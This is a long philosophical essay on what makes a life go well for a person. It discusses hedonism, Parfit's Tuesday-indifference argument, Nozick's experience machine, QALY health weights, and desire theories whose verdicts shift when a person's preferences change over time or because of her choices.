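Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks when anyone could use the theory in practice, and tries to work out what the separate value judgment that Kahneman and colleagues require would have to include. One requirement is that the measurement captures everything the person feels. A colonoscopy patient who rates her pain may also feel fear, hope and even curiosity. Another is that the episode could be added to any life without changing the rest of it. Read still doubles up in fear when he recalls a painful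 colonoscopy he had as a PhD student, so an hour's ratings would have missed much of its effect on him. He can't think of any episode that meets this second requirement, and concludes that the theory may be usable for very few episodes, or none, unless the episode is a whole life.

This is a serious problem for measuring wellbeing with questionnaires, but it does not count against hedonism. A hedonist can agree that only the lifetime total matters and that nobody knows how to measure it. Read's third point could count against hedonism. According to legend, Vincent van Gogh struggled all his life for no reward, and he might still have preferred that life to a happy and unremarkable one. If he would have been right to prefer it for his own sake, even a perfect measurement of his feelings would not fully capture how good his life was for him.

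### Parfit's argument from future agony

Van Gogh's case suggests that a person's preferences should sometimes outweigh her feelings. Derek Parfit argued from the opposite sort of case, in which feelings count although the person does not care about them. His target was *subjectivism about reasons*, the view that people only have reason to do what would satisfy their own desires. Edward sets out the argument, which concerns someone who doesn't care about future agony:

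1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism implies that this person has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a man who cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he does not care about. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit allows that people can have good reasons for choosing the worse of two pains, such as seeing it as a penance or wanting to toughen themselves. But this man chooses the worse pain only because it will fall on a Tuesday, which Parfit says is no reason to prefer it.

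Parfit thought that a less bizarre attitude had the same fault. Suppose someone gives full weight to any pain in the coming year and half weight to any pain after that. She will prefer three hours of pain just after the year ends to two hours just before, because she counts the three hours as one and a half.

Philosophers have attacked each premise. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a fearless young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. He knows that he could fall, be disabled and curse his younger self for the rest of his life, but he does not care. Many people would say he still has a reason to be careful, and so accept the first premise. Some subjectivists deny it because they think only present desires give reasons. David Sobel, also a subjectivist, accepts the first premise but rejects the second. He says that being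 in agony includes wanting it to stop, and that this future desire gives the person a reason now. Shemmer thinks both camps generalise too quickly, and that future suffering gives people present reasons in some cases but not in others.

### Is the Tuesday man making a mistake?

The philosopher Sharon Street rejects the first premise. Her 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, defends Parfit's character as an "ideally coherent eccentric", someone whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly. According to a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two versions of him.

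In one version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain only until Tuesday comes. At midnight he starts to care about it, and he bitterly regrets having booked the operation. Street points out that such a man works against himself, because on Monday he arranges to suffer the next day and on Tuesday he tries to cancel the arrangement.

In the other version, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street argues that if we imagine this man, whom she calls Indy, in enough detail, he no longer seems irrational. He notices the pain but it does not trouble him, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He may not be suffering in the usual sense.

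*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy seems reasonable only because his Tuesday pains are less bad. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So his preferences might track a difference in how pain feels rather than the date.

The post proposes a test in which Indy chooses between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On the Tuesday, the experimenters would make him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer more just so that it falls on a Tuesday, and he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

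I find it hard to see how Indy could escape this dilemma, and he isn't Parfit's character anyway. 

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay on intelligence and goals, quotes the original description, in which the man cares about pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. In this version, his attitudes conflict, and his Tuesday pains are as bad as anyone's.

Street could still insist that even this man makes no mistake by his own standards. The test doesn't refute her, because it relies on the intuition that he is irrational, which she need not share. But having coherent preferences may not be enough. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what people have most reason to want from what it is most rational for them to want, and holds that facts provide the reasons. On that view, the man could reason faultlessly from his preferences and still ignore a reason he has.

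The dispute is about what the man has reason to do on Monday, and neither answer implies that Tuesday's agony is harmless. As Shemmer notes, philosophers mostly agree that someone in agony has a reason to try to stop it. A subjectivist can therefore accept that the operation will be very bad for the man and deny only that this gives him a reason on Monday. The example is good evidence that a future experience can harm someone who is indifferent to it now, but weaker evidence that the feeling itself does the harm, since on Tuesday the man also wants the pain to stop.

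The argument does not carry over easily to the woman and her drug. A person in agony can't ignore it, and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad. People disagree much more about whether she would miss out on something good for her by refusing a pleasure she doesn't want.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the most famous argument against judging what is good for someone only by how it feels. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and everything would seem real to them. He thought people would have three reasons to refuse it. They want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

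Kriegel's version of the experience machine offers almost no benefit. It would reproduce the rest of your life exactly, except that one strawberry, disappointing in your real life, would taste amazing when you were 70. A zombie duplicate would take your place, so your family would never notice. Hedonism implies that you should accept, but Kriegel reports that most people would rather put up with the disappointing strawberry.

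People may also refuse because they already have a life and don't want to swap it. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to their real lives. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% would stay, compared with 46% of those told nothing about their real lives and 50% of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people simply wanted reality, far more of the Monaco group should have chosen to leave.

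In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reported that about 84% of his participants refused Nozick's original offer. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither option was his status quo, and asked which would be best for the stranger himself. About 55% chose the machine.

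Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain a good part of the usual refusal, but not all of it. Almost half of the people in Weijers's second scenario still chose reality for a stranger who would have enjoyed the machine more. These surveys were small, and some participants may have doubted that such a far-fetched device would work. Surveys also can't settle what is good for anyone, but these do bear on the common hedonist claim that the refusal is a bias, which they only partly support.

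Kriegel's strawberry example is especially vulnerable to this criticism because it sets a tiny gain against an enormous change. Another of his examples avoids the criticism by offering a choice between two lives, neither of which is already yours. Shakespeare writes one astonishing play after another, while Sisyphus grins as he pushes a rock up an endless hill. Suppose they feel exactly the same joy and fulfilment, and God offers you one of these lives after you die, with no memory of the choice. Kriegel would choose Shakespeare's life rather than toss a coin, even if Sisyphus had one extra second with a very good strawberry.

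Kriegel also argues that hedonism gives too little weight to experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Suppose the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, with no torture and a fair amount of joy. Under hedonism, that life has a value slightly below zero, so you should accept an offer to become a zombie, which feels nothing and whose life has a value of exactly zero. Kriegel would refuse, and he thinks refusing is perfectly rational. Perhaps seeing, remembering and understanding things are good for people even without pleasure.

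Adding up the value of years also causes a problem for that view. If an immortal sees and thinks but never feels pleasure or displeasure, and each of her years is worth even a little, then her endless life must eventually be worth more than 900 years of bliss, provided the years simply add up. Kriegel would choose the 900 years. Someone who agrees with him could say that each extra year without pleasure adds less than the one before, so that the total never passes a certain limit. But then a year's value depends on how many came before it, which separability rules out.

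### Two buttons and a rabbit

Refusing to enter the machine shows that people care about something besides their experiences, but not whether that something is good for them. A simpler example makes this distinction easier to see. The critic who challenged Byrnes with the red button also asked him to consider two other buttons, one that makes a rabbit disappear and one that makes it disappear painfully. Whichever you press, you also get a pill that makes you forget, so you can expect to feel the same afterwards.

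Most people would readily choose the first button. On Byrnes's account, they would do so because the thought of a rabbit in pain seems bad to them now, whatever they expect to feel later.

So a person can prefer one future to another even when both have the same predicted reward. But the painless button doesn't seem better for the person who presses it. If someone else secretly pressed the painful one, the rabbit would be the one harmed. People care about many things besides their own good, and if getting what they cared about always made them better off, it would be hard to explain how anyone could knowingly sacrifice herself for someone else.

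The experience machine may work the same way. Nozick asked what people would choose, and someone might refuse the machine because she wants to finish her research or look after her father, even if the machine would be better for her. Kriegel tries to exclude such motives by telling readers to think only of their own wellbeing, but people may not be able to set their other concerns aside. Weijers's question about the stranger excludes these motives better, because participants had to say what was best for him and their own projects were not affected. Nearly half chose reality, which is some evidence that many people think contact with reality is good for a person, and not merely something they want.

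The woman's −20 could be of either kind. She may think that chemically produced joy would be bad for her even while she enjoyed it, as Nozick's readers think about the machine. Or she may be repelled by something that has little to do with her own good, such as paying the people who sell the drug. Only the first reaction conflicts with the hedonist's claim that the drug would be good for her.

### Who should value states of health?

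Health services face a practical version of this problem when they compare treatments. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies the time a patient gains by a weight for her quality of life. The weights use the same scale as the dialysis ratings, on which 1 is full health. One common way to find the weights is to ask people to trade time for health. If someone thinks ten years with a condition would be as good as seven years in full health, the weight is 0.7.

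England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides whether the health service should pay for new treatments, prefers to have patients describe their own health on a standard questionnaire and a sample of the general public supply the weights used to value those health states. Most people in that sample have never been in the states they are valuing, so the weights come from their present preferences about imagined conditions.

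In *Interpretations of Utility and Their Implications for the Valuation of Health* (2008), Paul Dolan and Kahneman argued that such preferences are unlikely to reveal much about what it is like to live with a condition, and that economists should develop more direct measures of experience. Kahneman and colleagues had suggested in 1997 that when people imagine being paraplegic, they may mistakenly judge all the years that follow by the tragedy of becoming paraplegic.

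The choice of weights can change which treatments look worthwhile. The table shows how many QALYs one year of each benefit would be worth under the public's and the patients' ratings of life on dialysis, assuming that a cure restores full health.

| Benefit | Public's weight | Patients' weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year of life on dialysis for someone who would otherwise die | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| A year of full health instead of a year on dialysis | 0.61 | 0.44 |

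Using the weight patients give their own health raises the estimated value of keeping them alive but lowers that of curing them. An official who switched to this weight out of respect for patients' experience could end up spending less on transplants.

Dialysis patients' mood reports were not clearly worse than those of healthy people. If we valued a year of life by mood alone, a year on dialysis would count as roughly equal to a year in full health, and a cure would be worth almost nothing. Yet patients want transplants and wait for them. Either the mood reports missed something that patients feel, or being free of the machine is good for patients in some way that does not affect their average mood.

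One argument for using the public's preferences is that taxpayers fund the service and any of them might need it, so they could reasonably ask it to protect them against the conditions they most want to avoid. Another is that patients may have adapted partly by expecting less from life, and it would be unfair to treat that as proof that they have lost little. But neither argument justifies using a forecast that is wrong. If someone would give up years of life to avoid dialysis only because she wrongly expects to be miserable on it, the weight she supplies carries her mistake into decisions about other people's treatment.

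Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits has preferred weights from people who have the condition. Those weights can still come from asking people what they would trade for better health, in which case they reflect patients' preferences rather than how patients feel. Another method would be to keep asking the public but first show them how patients describe their days, which would correct some of their bad forecasts. Someone who believed every description might still give up two years of life to avoid dialysis, because she wants to travel and hates the idea of depending on a machine.

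## If preferences decide what is good for someone, do present or later ones count?

On a desire theory, avoiding dialysis could be good for someone who wants to travel, even if she would have felt fairly well on it. But people want different things at different ages. If she wants to travel at thirty but would rather stay at home at seventy, a desire theorist has to say which desire decides how good her later years are for her.

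The question is hardest when her choice changes what she later wants, as a dose of the drug might. We can start with the simpler case, where her later wants will be the same whatever she chooses, though that is difficult too.

### Hare's requirement of prudence

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a child who wants to ride a roller coaster on a distant birthday, say his fiftieth, but no longer wants to when the day comes. If the child's attitude to the ride is +10 and the man's is −5 (invented figures), should anyone planning the birthday give the childhood wish any weight?

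In the terms of the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, the child's wish is a *now-for-then preference*, which he holds now about what happens later. The man's reluctance is a *then-for-then preference*, which he will hold later about what happens at that time. The child also has *now-for-now preferences*, such as wanting to talk about roller coasters over breakfast.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare says that we should have a "dominant or overriding preference now" for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. A child who met this requirement would care more about what he will want at fifty than about his present wish for the ride, and would leave the birthday free. The calculation excludes that wish but includes his pleasure in looking forward to the ride, because he wants that pleasure now.

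Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that this requirement can easily look ad hoc. Hare also held that anyone who fully imagines having a preference in some situation will form an equally strong preference about what should happen to her in that situation. That might explain how the child could come to share the man's reluctance. But the child would still want the ride, and that +10 would outweigh the −5 he would form by imagining the man's reluctance. Hare avoids this result by excluding the child's wish, but he needs a separate reason to do so.

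### Acting on what one wants now

Parfit's *present-aim theory* has a different implication for the child. In its simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has when she acts. The child therefore has reason to buy a non-refundable ticket, but 44 years later the man has reason to stay at home, so the ticket is wasted even though both followed the theory.

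Parfit also described a critical version, which can reject some desires as irrational, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. This probably wouldn't help with the roller coaster, because wanting a ride isn't obviously irrational.

The present-aim theory is about reasons, so someone could accept it and still think the ride would be bad for the man. On a theory of wellbeing with the same structure, the ride would be good for him when he is six and bad for him when he is fifty. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, considers this a big drawback, because it leaves no stable answer to whether someone's life is getting better or worse.

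Parfit used the present-aim theory to challenge the view that a rational person cares equally about every part of her own life but need not care about anyone else's. If she can ask why she should make a sacrifice for another person, she can also ask why she should make one now for herself in forty years. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future, because the psychological connections to it are usually weaker. A six-year-old and the man he becomes may share few memories or aims.

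Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, answers that a person who sacrifices for her own future gets something back. The patient who puts up with the dentist keeps her teeth, whereas someone who sacrifices for a stranger may get nothing. A critic could reply that the patient's present self gets nothing back either. Brink thinks that anyone who divides a life this way has no good reason to stop before reaching single moments, and that a self lasting only a moment could not act or receive a benefit. Brink allows the child to give less weight to his fiftieth birthday because he may not live to see it, but not just because it is far away.

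This is a good reason for the child to care about what will be good for him at fifty. But Brink points out that equal concern for all of one's life is compatible with any account of what is good for a person. That leaves open whether the childhood wish helps determine how good the birthday is.

### Giving every age a say

Hare treats all ages of a person equally by letting the preferences he has at each age decide what is good for him at that age. Letting the preferences from every age influence how we judge the whole life would also treat them equally. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) develops a theory of this kind, in which a prudent person acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want.

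Bricker describes a man who achieves everything he set out to do in his youth but looks back on it with disgust in old age. His life went as planned by his early standards, but he wasted it by his later ones. Bricker would combine the man's preferences from different times into a single "timeless" ranking rather than accept either verdict alone. This ranking might not match the preferences the man had at any point in his life.

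If we simply add up preferences, the roller-coaster ride is worth 10 − 5 = +5, and the man should spend his birthday on a ride he doesn't want. This is hard to believe, and even harder if longer-lasting wishes count for more, because the boy could then strengthen the case for the ride just by wanting it for another ten years.

Bricker can avoid many such results because he combines preferences between whole possible worlds, which include what the person wants in them. He imagines ordering dinner and wanting to have dessert afterwards, without realising that the meal will leave him too full to want it. If he wants dessert only on condition that he still wants it when it comes, he does not now prefer a world where he gets an unwanted dessert. The child's wish is probably conditional in the same way. If asked whether he wanted to ride at fifty even if he hated the idea by then, the child might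 well say no.

Other desires are unconditional. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in future, even if he becomes a dishonest, lazy person who hates honesty and health. Bricker's example is a man who has spent his life trying to write a masterpiece and become famous after his death. He finishes the book just as he falls ill with a deadly disease, and sending it to a publisher is one of the last things he can do. If the book does make him famous, he will already be dead and will no longer have any desires.

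### Wanting something while you have it

On Chris Heathwood's version of desire theory, a person benefits from something only if she wants it while she has it. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, quotes Heathwood's advice to judge an outcome by how well it would satisfy the desires the person will have if it comes about. The man on the roller coaster doesn't want to be there, so the ride does him no good, however much he wanted it when he was six.

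Heathwood's version also allows for self-sacrifice, which some desire theories rule out, as Mark Overvold argued in 1980. Raibley considers a dissident who wants democratic reform more than anything. She joins a protest that will help bring it about, knowing that the state will execute her for it. If we judged her choice by what she wants when she makes it, dying would be best for her. On Heathwood's approach, we compare dying with the decades of satisfied desires she would otherwise have had, and it is very probably worse for her.

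The theory does less well with the man who wanted posthumous fame. In a similar example from Bykvist, a writer falls into a coma just after finishing her great work, and the book comes out while she is unconscious. She no longer has any desires, so Heathwood's rule implies that publication does not benefit her. Many people would say it makes her life at least a little better.

If so, it is hard to say when she benefits. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman discusses someone who hopes for ten years to save a troubled marriage, then divorces and remarries happily. The failure of the first marriage can't make those ten years any worse from day to day, because they are already past, but Velleman thinks it can make the life as a whole worse. He then supposes that the person had also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with someone else. Staying and leaving would each satisfy one old desire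 and frustrate the other, but Velleman still prefers the life in which the years of effort make the first marriage happy.

Velleman's view would explain why the book seems to matter more than the roller coaster. The writer worked for years on her book, while the child only made a wish. But if the work makes the difference, then satisfying a past desire isn't valuable in itself. Velleman accepts this conclusion, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to explain wellbeing by desires alone.

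### An adventurous youth and a quiet old age

The same disagreement arises over whole periods of a life. In an example from Thomas Nagel, someone prefers adventure when young and quiet when old, and gets each at the right time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, assigns numbers to the person's attitudes:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude when young | +10 | −5 |
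| Attitude when old | −3 | +7 |

Bykvist distinguishes three theories of how attitudes like these determine wellbeing during each period. On the *attitude theory*, a person benefits at the time she has the attitude, so we add across each row. On the *object theory*, she benefits when the thing she has an attitude towards happens, so we add down each column. On the *satisfaction theory*, as on Heathwood's rule, her wellbeing in a period depends only on the attitudes she has during that period towards that same period.

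| Theory | Wellbeing in youth | Wellbeing in old age | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| Object | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Satisfaction | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The attitude and object theories always give the same total because they add the same four numbers. They differ only in how much wellbeing they assign to each period. Bykvist, who defends the satisfaction theory, thinks the −5 and −3 affect how good the life is as a whole but not how good any particular part of it is. He doesn't settle how much weight they should get, but at full weight they would bring his total down to 9 as well.

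Moreno thinks the attitude and object theories answer different questions. She imagines someone who owns a watch and a ring all her life, and likes only the watch when she is young and only the ring when she is old. We can ask how well off the two objects make her while she is young, or how good the ring is for her over her whole life. Nobody would confuse these questions. They are easier to confuse when a person has attitudes to periods of her own life, because her youth is both a time when she has attitudes and something she has attitudes about. On Moreno's view, the 5 measures roughly how well off she is in her youth, and the 7 measures how good her youth is for her.

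Bykvist objects that the attitude theory can miss an obvious improvement. Suppose a woman rates her youth at −2 and her future at +2 while she is young, then in old age rates her youth at −4 and her present life at +4. The attitude theory gives her a total of zero in each period, although she has gone from disliking her life to liking it. If the −4 and the +2 are swapped, the object theory has the same problem.

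Moreno replies that such examples mislead us if we don't ask what the attitudes are about. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. If she rates having grapes in old age highly, she is probably thinking about how much she would enjoy them now, and she may not care whether her older self gets any. An attitude like that should not count, which leaves only the attitude she has to each period while living through it. But if she does care about the other period, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that attitude. For example, hope for a better future might make a miserable youth worth living.

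The child may likewise be imagining himself on the roller coaster today, in which case his +10 doesn't measure how much he wants to ride it on his fiftieth birthday. If he does care about the birthday, the attitude theory implies that the man makes his own childhood go better by forcing himself onto the ride, while the object theory implies that the ride makes the man's birthday go better because the boy wanted it. Both implications are hard to accept, because the boy will never find out whether he got his ride and the man would rather be somewhere else. Hope can improve a childhood, but the child has that hope whether or not the ride happens.

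Perhaps a desire theorist could rely on agreement instead, and say that one period is better for a person than another if she prefers it during both. Bykvist shows that this rule can go round in a circle:

| | Period A | Period B | Period C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude during A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attitude during B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attitude during C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She prefers A to B during both A and B, B to C during both B and C, and C to A during both C and A. By the rule, A is better for her than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. All three earlier theories avoid this circle because they imply that the periods are equally good.

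### What a better-informed person would want

The child may want the ride only because he doesn't know what being fifty is like. Brandt thought facts could be used to criticise preferences as well as plans. In his chapter in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), he counts a preference as rationally criticised if it changes when the person vividly pictures what she has good reason to believe. Preferences that depend on false beliefs, a teacher's suggestions or one untypical experience are likely to fail this test.

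Peter Railton built a theory of a person's good from a similar idea in *Facts and Values* (1986). He asks what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. In one example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual one, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, the informed Lonnie has no use for a doctor's advice, but he might want the actual Lonnie to get some.

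David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could be informed enough to compare every life she might lead. To know what a life is like, she may have to live it, and some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Someone who has tried a dozen careers can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and never imagine leaving. She could try the lives one at a time and forget each before starting the next. But she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and it isn't clear that her reactions would be reliable.

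Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that anyone who took in so much information might end up with a different character, and it is unclear why her preferences should then decide what is good for the person she used to be. The woman in the drug example faces a small version of this problem. To be fully informed, she would have to know how the drug feels. If she could learn this only by taking it, the drug would already have changed her informed self's value function.

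These objections count against defining what is good for someone as what they would want with full information, but they do not show that information is unhelpful. Lonnie, for example, needs to learn only one fact about milk, and learning it would not make him a different person.

Even a perfect account of informed preferences would leave open which age's preferences should count. Raibley asks whether we should inform a person at 18, 50 or 85, since her tastes may change with age for reasons unrelated to information. An informed six-year-old might understand exactly how his older self will feel about roller coasters and want the ride anyway. Bykvist considers making ideal preferences stable by definition, so that an ideal person always wants whatever is valuable. Her preferences would then be redundant in the theory, because what is valuable would already determine what is good for her.

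### Living by one's values

Raibley starts from a theory that gives special importance to a person's values. On this view, to value something she must care about it for its own sake over a long time and see caring about it as part of who she is. It must also guide her feelings and decisions, and she must treat it as a reason for acting. She benefits when she knowingly realises one of her current values through her own activity, and how much she benefits depends on how important that value is to her at the time.

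This theory gives the child's wish no weight on his fiftieth birthday unless he still has it and it has become one of his values. It also implies that satisfying some trivial desires, such as an urge to knock down icicles, brings no benefit. That may exclude too much. If someone walking through a market suddenly wants an apple and eats one, Raibley thinks she should benefit slightly, although apples are not among her values.

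A more serious problem is that people's stable values can conflict with what their bodies or emotions need. Raibley discusses a woman with severe anorexia who refuses food and feels in control of herself. If thinness is one of her values, the theory implies that each refusal is directly good for her to some degree, even if the overall effect is terrible. He also discusses Daniel Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who cares more about wealth and status than about happiness. She has plenty of both but is anxious and mildly depressed. She knows she could be happy as a teacher or painter, but she would not switch.

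Raibley responds by revising the theory so that a person does well to the extent that she realises her values and has a stable ability to keep doing so. Physical and emotional health are part of that ability, so he counts them as good for her in themselves and not just as means. The woman with anorexia is damaging her capacity to work, keep up friendships and look after people she loves. Raibley adds that a person's values should respond to her experience, and Claudia's do not respond well enough. He judges how well someone is doing by how closely she resembles a model of a well-functioning agent.

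These revisions give more believable verdicts, but they also mean that a person's preferences no longer fully settle what is good for them. Health would be good for the woman with anorexia even if she did not want it. Raibley can say that health supports her other values, but this is less convincing if she now cares only about thinness. In Claudia's case, he has to say that her unhappiness counts against her way of life even though she has considered and accepts it. So a theory that started from what people value has to give some independent weight to how their lives feel.

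## What if the choice will change the chooser's preferences?

The six-year-old's decision about whether to buy a roller-coaster ticket for his fiftieth birthday won't affect how he feels about roller coasters by then, but some decisions do change what people want. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who is thinking of getting married and knows how it would affect her. If she marries, her standards for marriage will rise so high that her own falls short, and she will prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married.

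He also describes the reverse case, in which a philosopher can either take a job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and would come to prefer whichever life she chose.

Neither person can decide by asking what she will want later, because what she will want depends on what she decides. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist asks what a prudent person should do in such a situation. In his 2007 paper, he asks which life would be better for her.

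### Bykvist's grid

Bykvist represents these cases with a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have if she led a certain life, and each column gives the possible attitudes to one life. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. These numbers fit the marriage case:

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
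| --- | --- | --- |
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

In this grid, Bykvist assumes that both lives last equally long, and that the chooser's attitudes stay the same throughout each life and concern the life as a whole. He also assumes that she has no preferences a desire theorist would want to exclude, such as confused or borrowed ones. These assumptions leave only the conflict between her possible selves.

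Desire theorists usually accept that a person's desires determine what is good for her, so a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while leading it. They also usually accept that her preferences determine what is better for her, so one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Bykvist calls this second principle Dominance and shows that it contradicts the first.

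Suppose that a woman can live in a city or a village, and that village life would make her more cheerful about everything. (The setting is invented, but the numbers are Bykvist's.)

| | Attitude to city life | Attitude to village life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If she lives in the city | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in the village | 8 | 6 |

In the city she would be neutral about her life, so city life is not good for her. In the village she would favour her life, so village life is good for her. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so city life is not better for her than village life. But she would prefer city life in either place. In the city she would rate city life 0 and village life −2, and in the village she would rate them 8 and 6. By Dominance, city life is then better for her, which contradicts the first conclusion.

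### Ways out that Bykvist rejects

If her wish to marry depends on how she would come to feel about it, as a wish for dessert does, full information might make her possible selves agree. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want it regardless of how she would come to feel.

We could instead say that each life is better relative to one set of attitudes and worse relative to another. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell the woman which life would be better for her, only that her possible selves would disagree, which she already knew.

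Another option is to go by the attitudes she actually has. If that means the attitudes she has in the life she ends up leading, the philosopher's life is best for her only if she becomes a philosopher. She would have to know what she will choose before she could work out what to choose, which would leave her nothing to decide. If it means the attitudes she has in the real world, those attitudes would also determine how good her life would have been if she had become a completely different person. Bykvist objects that a desire theory is attractive largely because it can adjust to such differences.

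Economists might give up the idea that a life is good or bad for someone and keep only comparisons between lives. Bykvist objects with the example of a person whose attitude to two possible lives depends on which one she leads. In one she would detest both, at −20 each, and in the other she would love both, at +20 each. She has no preference between them in either life, so a theory that uses only comparisons implies that they are equally good for her, even though she would hate living one and love living the other. Adding up all her possible attitudes to each life gives the same bad answer, because −20 and +20 sum to zero for both.

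A simple way to count regret as well is to take her attitude to the life she leads and subtract the amount by which she prefers the best alternative. Suppose she would be neutral about life in her present job and would favour life in a new one to degree 20, whichever job she had. The new job seems better for her. But suppose that taking it would also make her long, to degree 100, for a third life. Her regret would then be 80, so the new job would score 20 − 80 = −60, while staying put would score 0 − 20 = −20. On this scoring, she should refuse a job she would like because it would make her long for another life, even if nobody could ever live that life. Bykvist thinks this counts regret twice, because if the longing made her miserable, she would already favour her life less.

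### How a life seems to the person leading it

Bykvist's solution is to let each possible self judge only the life she leads, which means comparing the numbers on the grid's diagonal from the top left. The married woman's attitude to being married is −2, and the single woman's attitude to being single is 6, so staying single is better for her. As a single woman she would rate marriage at 8, but this makes no difference because it is her attitude to a life she has not led. By the same rule, the village is better than the city. Bykvist gives up Dominance and keeps the principle that a life is good for someone if she would favour it while leading it.

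The rule requires comparing the attitudes of possible selves who can't both exist, which may seem impossible. In the marriage case, we only need to know that she would dislike one life and like the other. Comparing two lives she would like is harder. Bykvist points out that people already compare the strength of different people's attitudes, as in "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath", and that anyone who compares the strengths of preferences across possible selves faces the same difficulty.

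Under this rule, the woman in the drug example would compare how she would feel about her whole life if she became someone who took the drug with how she would feel about it if she never did. Her present reaction of −20 has no weight in itself. The +80 isn't enough to decide the question either, because it is a forecast about one experience, and a user might find every dose wonderful but hate a life built around getting the next one.

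But suppose the drug would also make her approve of that life by removing every wish that conflicted with it. That approval would count in full under Bykvist's rule.

### A pill for wanting what you have

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks such approval should not count in the same way. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), he asks whether prudence is neutral between getting what you prefer and being made to prefer what you get. His example is Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or a pill that will permanently make her want to remain a pilot.

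Yu (2022) makes the example more exact in *Hidden Desires*. If Faith takes the tests, she will pass. If she takes the pill, it will completely replace her desire to be an astronaut with an equally strong desire to be a pilot. Either way, she will have one strong desire and it will be satisfied. A desire theorist seems committed to saying that prudence leaves the choice open, but Dorsey thinks Faith clearly should take the tests.

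Dorsey accepts that Faith would be just as well off with the pill. But he thinks the strength of a prudential reason depends on a list of the things that would benefit her, ranked by how much, and not on how well off she would end up. On a desire theory, the list contains what she wants. Being an astronaut is near the top of Faith's list, which gives her a reason to take the tests. Being a pilot isn't on the list and will be added only if she takes the pill. Dorsey argues that a fact can't count in favour of an action if it becomes a reason only because she performs the action. By taking the pill, Faith would make being a pilot count as good for her rather than respond to anything good about it. He calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning that there is no prudential reason for or against it, and failing to become an astronaut imprudent.

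Heathwood disagrees. His version of desire theory counts only what people want while they have it, and he doesn't see how prudence could favour one option if Faith would be equally well off either way. In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, Heathwood (2024) suspects that three features of the example bias readers against the pill: most people dislike the idea of mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement.

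He first replaces the pill with ordinary thinking. Suppose Faith has all the relevant information, but being a pilot will appeal to her more if she thinks about her decision a little longer. Dorsey's argument seems to imply that she should stop thinking and take the tests.

Heathwood then removes the other two features. A man, Riesen, has to paint his house white or grey. He has never had a view about this before, and neither colour is objectively better. He now prefers white but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. Choosing white at once is no more prudent than thinking longer and choosing grey.

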